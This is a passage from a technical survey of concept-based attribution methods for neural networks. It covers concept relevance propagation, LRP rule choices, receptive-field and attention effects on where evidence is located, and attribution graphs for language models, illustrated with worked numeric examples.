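Here $\theta$ is the list of conditions, such as the class "dog" and the filter for "fur". In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps or blocks a filter's relevance at every position. Layers without a condition let all relevance through. Choosing two filters in the same layer gives the sum of their maps, while setting conditions in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through a selected unit in each of those layers.

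The mask does not change the forward pass, so blocking a unit does not switch it off. The map therefore divides up the network's actual score. Each backward step is linear in the relevance, so the maps for all the filters in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

The relevance map depends on whether relevance starts from the class score or from the unit. In the example, starting from the activation of $h_2$ assigns relevance 0 and 3 to the two inputs, while starting from the class score and tracing through $h_2$ assigns 0 and 6. If the output weight of $h_2$ were −2 instead of 2, the first map would stay the same, but the second would become (0, −6), showing that $h_2$ counts against the class.

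*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* applies the method to the DNA network, which shows that it isn't limited to images. Relevance starts at the output for one cell type and passes back through one unit to the sequence, so the map shows which bases that unit uses for that cell type.

### Ranked concepts, atlases and graphs

One ordinary backward pass gives every filter a total relevance for the prediction, and a reviewer can rank the filters by this total. Each top-ranked filter then gets its own heatmap and example images in which the filter was highly relevant.

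Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Such maps almost always highlight a bird's head or upper body, so this one revealed little about what distinguishes a flicker from other species. The ranked filters were more specific, with two for "dots" located on the torso, one for "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings, and those for "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The researchers chose these names from the example images and describe them as subjective. They also note that the "black eyes" filter is not specific to birds, since black eyes also occur in pictures of cats and dogs.

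A reviewer can also start from a place in the image. For a region $\mathcal I$, the relevance of a filter is

$$R_{\mathcal I}(x\mid\theta)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}R_i(x\mid\theta)$$

where the sum covers only the pixels in the region. A concept atlas divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, computes this sum for every filter and labels each patch with the highest-ranking one. For the flicker, "red spot" and "black eyes" dominated the head and "dots" most of the upper body. The atlas also listed the second-ranked filter for each patch, and "red spot" turned up there for a strip of red in the tail feathers. This is easy to miss on a map of the whole bird. Achtibat and colleagues used the same regional ranking to find the filters behind the watermark on the safe.

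The third display is a graph that shows how the network builds a concept. It uses the relevance that passes from a filter $j$ to a filter $i$ in the layer below, summed over all positions. In the small example, the output passes 33 per cent of its relevance to $h_1$ and 67 per cent to $h_2$, and these percentages would label the two edges. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues started from a VGG-16 filter they called "animal on branch". Relevance passed from this filter down to "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby" for the branch, and to "colourful feathers" and "colourful threads" for the plumage.

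This graph describes one photograph and shows only the two strongest sources at each step. Other combinations can activate the same filter. A reviewer who wants to know whether the "animal on branch" filter ever activates without a branch would need graphs for many images, and should check how much relevance the omitted filters carry.

### Buttons that count for opposite classes

Filters with similar activations look redundant, and it is tempting to merge them to shorten the list. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 classifier. They collected each filter's example images, compared the activation maps of every pair of filters on those images by cosine similarity, and grouped filters that scored alike. One group responded to buttons, keys and roofing shingles. Four of its filters activated on similar parts of the same photographs, but their relevance differed:

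| Filter | Example images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Laptop-style keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Close to none | Close to none |

The round buttons of the remote control supported the answer, and the keyboard layout counted against it. An activation map would show all four filters responding to the buttons, so a reviewer might conclude that "buttons" supported the answer. Merging the filters would have cancelled some of the positive relevance with the negative. The network does use filter 446, which was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

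### Context in detection and segmentation

An ordinary heatmap adds little for a segmentation network, which outlines objects, because the heatmap tends to resemble the outline the network has already drawn. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues adapted CRP to segmentation networks and object detectors by changing where the relevance starts. For an object detector, it starts from the class score of one predicted box. A segmentation network gives every pixel a score for every class, so the relevance starts from all pixels where the chosen class has the highest score. An analyst can also restrict the starting pixels to a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus.

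Because the objects in the test images have known boxes or outlines, the researchers could also measure how much of each concept's evidence lies in the background. The context score of a concept over $n$ images is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\text{positive relevance outside the object in image }j}{\text{all positive relevance in image }j}$$

A score near 1 means that the concept contributes almost entirely through the object's surroundings. The score for the same concept can differ by class. For example, a wave-like texture is context for a boat, because it lies in the surrounding water, but it is part of a bird when it lies in the feathers.

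To validate the score, Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and recorded how much each concept's relevance changed. Across the networks, this change correlated with context scores from CRP heatmaps at 0.69, from activation maps at 0.65 and from Grad-CAM at 0.25. But activation maps strongly overestimated the amount of context. In a picture of several giraffes, for example, a filter for spotted skin activates on all of them, so every giraffe outside the chosen box counts as background. The check is limited because it measures changes in relevance, not in the network's output.

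For a few concepts, the researchers did test the effect on the network's output. When YOLOv6, an object detector, detected a frisbee, dog features had high relevance. When the researchers painted the dog out of a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog filters to zero while keeping the dog in the picture lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent, but did not significantly affect scores for frisbees without a dog nearby. The second result is smaller but more specific, since painting out a dog changes many other things in the picture.

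In the same test, removing the "person" filters affected surfboard detections more than removing the "surfboard" filters affected person detections. In some pictures, switching off three background filters made the network miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard. Motzkus and colleagues had found surfboards highlighted in maps for detected people, but in YOLOv6, at least, surfboard detection depends more on the "person" filters than person detection does on the "surfboard" filters.

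### When a unit is not a concept

These displays treat each filter as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it generally takes a set of filters to encode a concept, and Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, note that neurons can be redundant or encode several concepts. If a filter responds to both watermarks and whiskers, its map can mix them. Conditioning on a class helps only if just one of them matters to that class. If a concept is spread over five filters, each map shows only part of it, and perhaps none of the five ranks high enough for a reviewer to look at it.

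The routes also depend on how the computation is divided among the network's hidden units. Suppose a network has hidden units $g_1=2x_1$ and $g_2=7x_2$. Its output is $g_1+g_2$, which equals the earlier example's output for every input, and its ordinary heatmap is also (2, 7), but $x_2$ has one route instead of two. The method is meant to explain a particular network, so a reviewer can't treat the number of routes as a property of the task.

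An analyst who doubts that individual units are the right thing to mask can mask something else, such as the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. Relevance must then also pass separately through the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that removing the residuals at the points where the model carries information from layer to layer severely damaged its performance.

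### One score, several ways to divide it

The proportional rule is one way to pass relevance down. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 3. The proportional rule gives them 4 and −1. LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions and gives them 3 and 0. LRP-γ gives positive contributions more weight but keeps the negative ones, and with $\gamma=1$ the shares are about 3.43 and −0.43. All three pairs add up to 3, so conservation alone doesn't determine which one is right. LRP-z⁺ never produces negative shares from a positive score, so a reviewer who used it throughout the network could not find evidence against a class, such as the keyboard layout in the remote control.

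Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues compared the rules by setting filters to zero in order of their relevance and measuring how far the output fell. Higher scores are better. UNet and DeepLabV3+ are segmentation networks, and the other two are object detectors.

| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε (proportional) | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP-γ | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
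| LRP-z⁺ | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Every form of relevance did better than activation, and the proportional rule did best on three of the four networks. But its scores were noisier than those of the other two rules, varying more between objects of the same class. The researchers consider LRP-γ a good compromise. Under LRP-γ, a reviewer would still have to study between 18 and 41 per cent of the filters to cover 80 per cent of the relevance. In a layer with 512 filters, 18 per cent is about 92 filters.

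Rules can also differ between layers. In the first layer, the DNA study uses a "flat" rule, which divides a unit's relevance evenly over its input positions, regardless of their weights. This smooths the map but hides which base within a first-layer filter's window mattered most to that filter.

### Conserved relevance and the effect of removal

In the small example, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 9 to 2. The difference is 7, exactly its relevance. This always works in a purely linear network, but You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show how it fails once a network multiplies its inputs. Let $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A common rule gives half the relevance to each factor of a product. The result depends on where the brackets are:

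| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each row of relevance adds up to 24, as conservation requires, but the two rows differ on which input matters most, and neither gives the effect of removing an input. Conservation guarantees that the method accounts for the whole score, but not that it shows what would happen if an input or a unit changed.

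Products like this are common in transformers, the design behind today's language models. In an attention layer, each position collects values from other positions, multiplied by weights that the network also computes from the input. AttnLRP, a set of propagation rules for transformers, splits the relevance evenly between weights and values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. You et al. compared both methods' relevance scores with the effect of removing one word at a time from the input to BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26.

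Removing single words is also an imperfect standard, because if two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing even though the model uses both. When You and colleagues removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than CP-LRP on the short reviews. A method's name also doesn't fully specify its implementation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks.

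Relevance can still predict the effect of an intervention well when the rules suit the network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt and measures the change in output. Doing this for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the change from gradients. RelP replaces the gradient with the factor $\rho$ by which LRP would multiply the component's activation:

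$$\text{estimated change}=(a_{\text{second}}-a_{\text{first}})\cdot\rho$$

The prompts were sentences in which the model has to identify who received an object, and the second prompt swapped the two names. For the outputs of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks in GPT-2 Large, the relevance estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for gradients. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. These tests cover short, templated sentences, so they support using relevance to choose what to test more than they support using it in place of a test.

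### Single neurons and learned dictionaries in transformers

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to score single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the other MLP neurons to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and replacing the activations of those neurons instead removed nearly all of that preference. The relevance scores came from a simplified backward pass, but the researchers tested the neurons in the original model.

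The result weakens the case against single units, at least for this task. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, while about 100 dictionary entries explained most of it. Arora and colleagues attribute much of such gaps to which activations earlier work treated as neurons. An MLP block computes a wide list of activations, then compresses it into an output. Circuits built from the wide list were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output, and with RelP they were as compact as circuits of dictionary entries. Using neurons also avoids the residual. But it doesn't make them easy to name, and subject-verb agreement is a much narrower task than recognising a bird.

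CRP reached vision transformers more slowly. In January 2025, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues wrote that it was not yet available for them and enlarged activation maps instead. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, then scored the dictionary entries of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They worked at the end of the image encoder and did without LRP. Their score multiplies an entry's activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the output $y$:

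$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the entry were zero. It is a reasonable shortcut there because only a normalisation and a projection separate the entry from the output. Deeper in the network, gradients become less reliable.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, used AttnLRP to trace dictionary entries in CLIP's image encoder back to the pixels. They object that CRP gives a fragmented view of a concept because it ties its maps to a class score. They instead start the relevance from the entry's own activation. In an insertion test that tracked this activation rather than a class score, AttnLRP did best, followed closely by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients was the most faithful method for the links between concepts in different layers.

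The objection has some merit when the goal is to learn what an entry means across the whole dataset. But CRP is useful to a reviewer checking one prediction because it ties the map to the class score, whereas a map that starts from the entry can't show whether the entry counted for or against the answer.

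## When a concept is active in one place because of evidence in another

Visual-TCAV and ConEx compute a concept map on the grid of a deep layer and enlarge it to the size of the image. This assumes that each position in the layer depends mainly on the pixels underneath it. That is roughly true of early convolutional layers, but deep layers combine information from wide areas, and the attention layers of a transformer can carry information from any position to any other. A concept can therefore be active over a patch of floor because of an object elsewhere in the image. In a language model, a concept can be active at one word because of another word.

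### How wide an area one position draws on

A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A filter in the next layer combines 3 × 3 positions that each cover several pixels, and pooling moves those positions further apart. Consider a network for 48 × 48 pixel images with four blocks, each made of one 3 × 3 convolution and one 2 × 2 pooling step. One position covers 4 × 4 pixels after the first block, 10 × 10 after the second, 22 × 22 after the third and 46 × 46 after the fourth. The last feature map has only 3 × 3 positions, so enlarging it to the size of the image turns each position into a tile of 16 × 16 pixels. The activation in the middle tile can depend on about eight times as many pixels as the tile contains.

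These areas are upper limits. Pixels near the centre reach the position by many more routes than pixels at the edge, so most of the influence usually comes from a smaller, roughly bell-shaped region, the effective receptive field. In their 2026 framework for vision models, Kim and colleagues object that neither area identifies the pixels that drove an activation in one particular photograph. They therefore define an instance-specific effective receptive field. For a feature $k$ with activation $z_k$ in image $I$, it is the set of scores

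$$A(p\mid z_k,I)\quad\text{for every pixel or patch }p$$

where $A$ is the contribution of $p$ to the activation. This is input-to-concept attribution, and the definition works with any attribution method, so two analysts can get different fields for the same activation.

### Emptying one position at a time

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested whether feature-map positions match image positions. They took the last feature map of a convolutional network, a 7 × 7 grid, and searched for a change to the image that would leave one chosen position with no activation. With $a_k$ for the activations at position $k$, each step of the search is

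$$\bar x\leftarrow\bar x-\frac{1}{255}\,\frac{g}{\max|g|},\qquad g=\frac{\partial\,\lVert a_k(\bar x)\rVert_1}{\partial\bar x}$$

The search starts from the original image $x$ and runs for 500 steps. The difference $|\bar x-x|$, converted to greyscale and blurred, shows which pixels had to change. If the usual assumption held, the changes would lie under position $k$.

When ResNet101 classified a photograph of a bear, some positions depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. Zhang and Günther then compared three face-recognition networks of increasing depth on a face in profile. In the shallowest network, each position corresponded to a fairly fixed area of the picture. In the two deeper networks, these areas were larger and had shifted. Positions in the top row of the grid depended on the middle of the face, whereas an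 enlarged map would have placed that evidence at the top of the picture.

These examples don't establish how often or how far positions shift. Zhang and Günther's search, which they adapted from a method for adversarial attacks, can also reach its target with changes that mean nothing to a person, a problem Hammersborg and Strümke met in their own search. A pixel can move through its whole brightness range in 255 steps, so a map may partly reflect how the network treats a heavily altered picture.

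The numerical tests concern class scores, for which the search lowers the score of the correct class instead of emptying a position. Zhang and Günther used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They measured the overlap with the object's box, and how far performance fell after removing the highest-ranked pixels (higher is better for both):

| Method | Overlap (%) | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
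|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.76 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.81 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 46.09 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

FAME is clearly better at finding the most important tenth of the pixels, but it loses its lead by the time half the picture has been removed. This fits the idea that enlarged maps misplace the strongest evidence, although a 7 × 7 map would also do worse because it is coarse. Zhang and Günther tested only convolutional networks and describe the method as relatively slow.

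### The floor and the pills

In a vision transformer, each image patch has its own list of activations, called a token, and attention mixes information between tokens. Suppose one patch shows floor and another shows spilled pills. The pills' token holds a value of 5 that feeds a concept, and the floor's token holds nothing relevant. If the floor's token takes 80 per cent of its input from the pills' token, the concept's activation on the floor is $0.8\times5=4$. If the pills' token takes only 40 per cent of its input from itself and the rest from irrelevant patches, the activation on the pills is $0.4\times5=2$. The activation map is then brightest on the floor, although all the activation came from the pills.

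In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a real case like this in CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the image encoder, using 500 million image patches, and call the autoencoder's dictionary entries features. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces relevance back from the feature's activation at that patch's token, first through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer with AttnLRP. The resulting map highlighted spilled pills.

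To check such maps, the researchers ran an insertion test, in which they restored patches to a blank image and tracked how fast the feature's activation recovered. Across the layers, it recovered much faster when they restored patches in order of attribution than in order of the feature's activation, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution gave a modest gain even for features that are active in the right place.

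The test supports the claim that the highlighted patches can reactivate the feature. Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A heatmap can't establish that, because it gives each patch a share of one activation. The map could look much the same whether the pills and the face can each activate the feature alone or are both necessary. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to remove the face and keep the pills, then do the reverse.

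Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in every layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches lay somewhere other than the attributed evidence. Before layer 9 such features were rare, and all of them belonged to the class token, an extra token that summarises the image and corresponds to no patch. The share peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. The researchers call this judgement subjective, and it assumes that the attribution maps are correct. On these figures, the older practice of locating the evidence from the activation map is usually safe, but the map alone doesn't show when the location is wrong. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to image generators, still takes the patch at a feature's most active token as the visual evidence for that feature.

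### From "causal" to "concept-anchored"

The same three researchers built this method into their 2026 framework, keeping the acronym but changing the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They no longer claim formal causal identification and describe the maps as a systematic way to generate plausible explanations, which is a fairer description of what relevance propagation provides.

The new examples show how much locating the evidence can matter for naming a feature. One feature in layer 22 was active at seemingly arbitrary places. Its attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit "3" on a ball in a third, so the researchers named it "Three". A feature of the class token has no most active patch. For one such feature, the maps highlighted green areas across the whole scene, so the researchers named it "Green Image".

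For convolutional networks, the framework replaces AttnLRP with sharing ratios. The activations $v_j$ at one position, before the ReLU, are the sum of parts $\hat v_{i\to j}$ that come from positions $i$ in the layer below. Each part receives the share

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

and the shares add up to 1. The receptive field of a position is then the weighted sum of the fields below it, all the way down to the pixels. For example, parts $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ add up to $(4,2)$, and their shares are $12/20=0.6$ and $8/20=0.4$.

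The shares describe the whole list of activations, so they can mislead when a concept makes up only part of it. If the concept vector in this example is $(0,1)$, its score is 2 and comes entirely from the second part, yet the receptive field gives 60 per cent of the weight to the first. A reviewer who wants the evidence for one concept should therefore start from that concept's score, as CaFE does, unless the concept accounts for nearly all the activation at that position.

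Kim and colleagues tested class heatmaps built from these fields on 752 images with outlined objects. On ResNet50, the version with a 28 × 28 grid scored 0.579 for how well the map fell within the object, compared with 0.424 for Grad-CAM. It also scored higher on fidelity, which compares the map with changes in the network's output (0.142 against 0.128). The more detailed version, at full image resolution, scored about the same on location (0.576) but only 0.082 on fidelity, below Grad-CAM. The scores depend on both the fields and the weights that combine them into a class map, and those weights come from a variant of Grad-CAM.

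The framework also links concepts in different layers. It rebuilds one layer's activations from a dictionary of concepts, runs the network from there to a later layer, and uses integrated gradients to attribute a later concept to earlier ones. In a picture of a tiger cat that ResNet50 had mistaken for a boxer dog, it found two competing routes. Concepts for striped fur and legs in the lower half of the picture led to "tiger cat", and concepts in the upper half led to "boxer". But the rebuilt activations differ a lot from the real ones. In the reported layers, the error was between 37 and 69 per cent of the length of the original activations, and the links leave out whatever that error contains.

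### Explaining the strongest activations instead of the concept vector

CaFE improves the map for a given feature, whereas Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, change what the map explains. They observed that concept vectors give noisy scores in transformers. Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the tokens people had labelled as part of a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the same region scored highly for both "animal" and "person". But the few highest scores were much more reliable, and Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these scores SuperActivators.

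They trace the pattern to attention. In a simplified attention head that both looks for a concept and passes it on, the concept score $s_i$ of token $i$ becomes

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\propto e^{\gamma s_is_j}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the head. Tokens with high scores attend most to other tokens with high scores. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and take ten tokens, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. After one layer the scores are 0.3, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap at the top has grown by 39 per cent and the gap below it by 27 per cent, so the strongest token stands out more. The eight tokens that had no trace of the concept now have some too, though nothing in their own patches changed. Goldberg and colleagues prove that with enough layers the relative differences among the strongest tokens fade again, but real networks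 seem to end before that happens.

The method detects whether a concept is present anywhere in an input by using only the highest token score. With concept vectors from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.83 on COCO, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. On GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with emotions, it reached 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative, the class token. Detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the scores inside the concept.

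To locate a concept, they average the activations of the SuperActivators in the input to get a local target. They then use an attribution method to explain the tokens' similarity to this target, rather than to the global concept vector as is usual. In one kitchen photograph, the map for the global "person" vector spread over jars and pans, while the map for the local target stayed mostly on the person. With the Llama concept vectors, the local target matched or improved the overlap with human labels for all nine attribution methods tested, on both COCO and PERSUADE, a collection of essays.

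The local target also had better insertion and deletion scores with every method, but these scores are harder to interpret. The tests track similarity to whichever target the map explains, so the two maps are scored on different quantities. An average of activations from the same photograph will naturally resemble that photograph more than a concept vector computed from many other photographs does.

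The average also includes everything else those tokens encode, so if the strongest "person" tokens carry information about the kitchen, the map partly shows evidence for the kitchen. Overlap with human labels isn't a conclusive test either, because a correct map of "Despair" could highlight pills outside the area someone labelled as despair, and the overlap score wouldn't count them as correct. The local target is most useful when the global vector mixes several variants of a concept and the input shows only one of them. The comparison covers only inputs in which the concept is present and at least one token passes the threshold, so it doesn't evaluate the maps for false alarms.

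### From image patches to words

Tools for inspecting language models usually highlight the words at which a feature is most active. This is misleading because attention lets a token carry information from everything before it. In most of today's language models, information only moves forwards, so a feature is often active some way after the words that caused it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method that computes links from words to features and from features to one another. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt.

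At each token, a transformer keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The MLP blocks, which process information within one token, are the hard part to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features are sparse, and each can add to the output of its own layer and all later layers.

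Because the substitute is imperfect, the researchers add an error node at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the true and the predicted output for the prompt under study. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used to normalise activations at their values from the original run. The new model now gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms were calculated for it.

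With everything else frozen, the only steps left between one feature and the next are additions and multiplications by constants. The direct link from a word to a feature is

$$A_{s\to t}=e_s^{\top}\,J\,w_t$$

where $e_s$ is the word's embedding (the list of numbers with which it enters the network), $J$ is the fixed linear map from the word's position to the feature's, and $w_t$ is the vector the feature uses to read the residual stream. Links from earlier features work the same way, with the feature's activation and its output vectors in place of the embedding. Adding up all the links that arrive at a feature gives its activation before the threshold.

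A direct link leaves out influence that passes through other features. To estimate a word's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each link, scale the links into each node to add up to 1, and sum over all paths. Suppose a feature gets 20 per cent of its input directly from the word "Digital", 60 per cent from an earlier feature and 20 per cent from an error node. If the earlier feature gets 80 per cent of its own input from "Digital" and 20 per cent from an error node, the word's total influence is $0.2+0.6\times0.8=0.68$, and the errors account for the remaining 0.32. Because this method ignores signs, a word that suppressed the feature can still have a high score, so a reviewer has to check the signs of the individual links.

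In the researchers' main example, a small 18-layer model completes an invented acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG". At the end of the prompt, features that promote "DA" and "DAG" are active, although neither string occurs in the prompt. The graph traces them back through features for the first letters of words to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". When the researchers reversed the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features, the "DA" features weakened, as the graph predicted. Highlighting the words where the "DA" features are active would have shown only the end of the prompt.

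### How much of the computation the graph covers

In one representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output started from words in the prompt. The other 39 per cent started from error nodes, which have no inputs, so nobody can trace that influence further back. The share depends heavily on the prompt. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the refusal came from.

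Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graph predicts what happens in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. In a broader test, they changed activations in both the frozen model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers, so short links are more trustworthy than long chains.

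The graph omits inactive features by default, even though some answers depend on features being suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known names suppress features for "can't answer", which a graph of active features would not show. The graphs are also large, so the researchers normally prune them to about a tenth of their nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

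### What frozen attention hides

The most serious limit comes from freezing attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but explains very little, because the interesting question is why the model attended to "Sally" rather than any other word. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended.

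Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. Before normalisation, an attention head's score for looking from token $q$ to token $k$ is a product of the activations at both places. If both are sums of features with activations $z$ and vectors $d$, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^{\top}W x_k=\sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)}z_j^{(k)}\,\bigl(d_i^{\top}W d_j\bigr)+\text{terms for biases and errors}$$

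Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the looking token and one at the other token, raised the score together. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

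Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both cases, the features involved in judging the statement received strong input from the word "banana", and the differences in that input did not explain the opposite answers. Different attention heads carried the input in each case. One set responded to a match between the colour and the fruit, and another to a mismatch. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. A graph with frozen attention would show "banana" as the evidence for both answers and miss the role of the colour word.

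Kamath and colleagues still explain only the scores, not the final attention pattern, which depends on how each token's score compares with the others. A token may receive the most attention because the others scored low, and an analyst has to look for such cases by hand. The method also uses sparse autoencoders between layers in place of transcoders, so links through the MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also from 2026, addresses the same question without a feature dictionary for each token. It splits the space in which tokens are matched into a few readable components, such as categories of meaning.

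### Other targets and other kinds of network

Most of the 2026 work keeps the frozen linear model and changes the graph's target or the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a linear probe that detects a concept as the target, so an analyst can trace the probe's score back to earlier features and tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for an image generator, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position in one of those steps. *DifFRACT* also combines biases and the constant part of the frozen attention pathway into a single number, which it leaves out of the decomposition.

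*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, and only features that capture the difference become nodes in its graph. It uses relevance propagation to trace links through the older model's MLP blocks, so one link can include indirect effects that Ameisen and colleagues would have split over several features. This makes the graph shorter, but an analyst can't see what happened inside a link.

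### One activation, five answers

The floor and the pills can show what each choice does to the result. Suppose now that the floor's token takes 80 per cent of its input from the pills only when there is a frowning face in the picture, and 20 per cent otherwise. The concept's activation on the floor is 4 with the face and 1 without it. The methods assign this activation of 4 as follows:

| Method | Pills | Face |
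|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the activation map | 0 (the floor gets the credit) | 0 |
| Attribution with frozen attention | 4 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 2 from the value | Some of the 2 assigned to the attention weight |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Removing the object from the picture | 4 | 3 |

The row for integrated gradients assumes that the attention weight rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the pills' value rises from 0 to 5. In the last row, the effects add up to 7 although the activation is only 4, because the activation needs both objects and so the two effects overlap. FAME would search for a way to bring the activation to zero. Removing the pills is enough to do that, so FAME's map might show little of the face.

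Freezing attention assigns no relevance to the face, even though removing the face would reduce the activation by three quarters. The method is therefore useful for finding what information reached the floor's token, but a poor choice for a reviewer who wants to know everything the concept depends on. Freezing attention can still give more accurate results in some cases. On You and colleagues' short film reviews, CP-LRP, which also freezes attention, estimated the effect of removing single words more accurately than AttnLRP did.

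An intervention can hold the same things fixed as the method it is supposed to check. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns from the original run in their perturbation experiments, to match the graphs. In the example, suppressing the face with attention fixed would leave the activation at 4, which would appear to confirm that the face had no effect. To test whether something in the input steers attention, a reviewer has to let the network recompute its attention after the change.

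## Models that compute their answer from concepts

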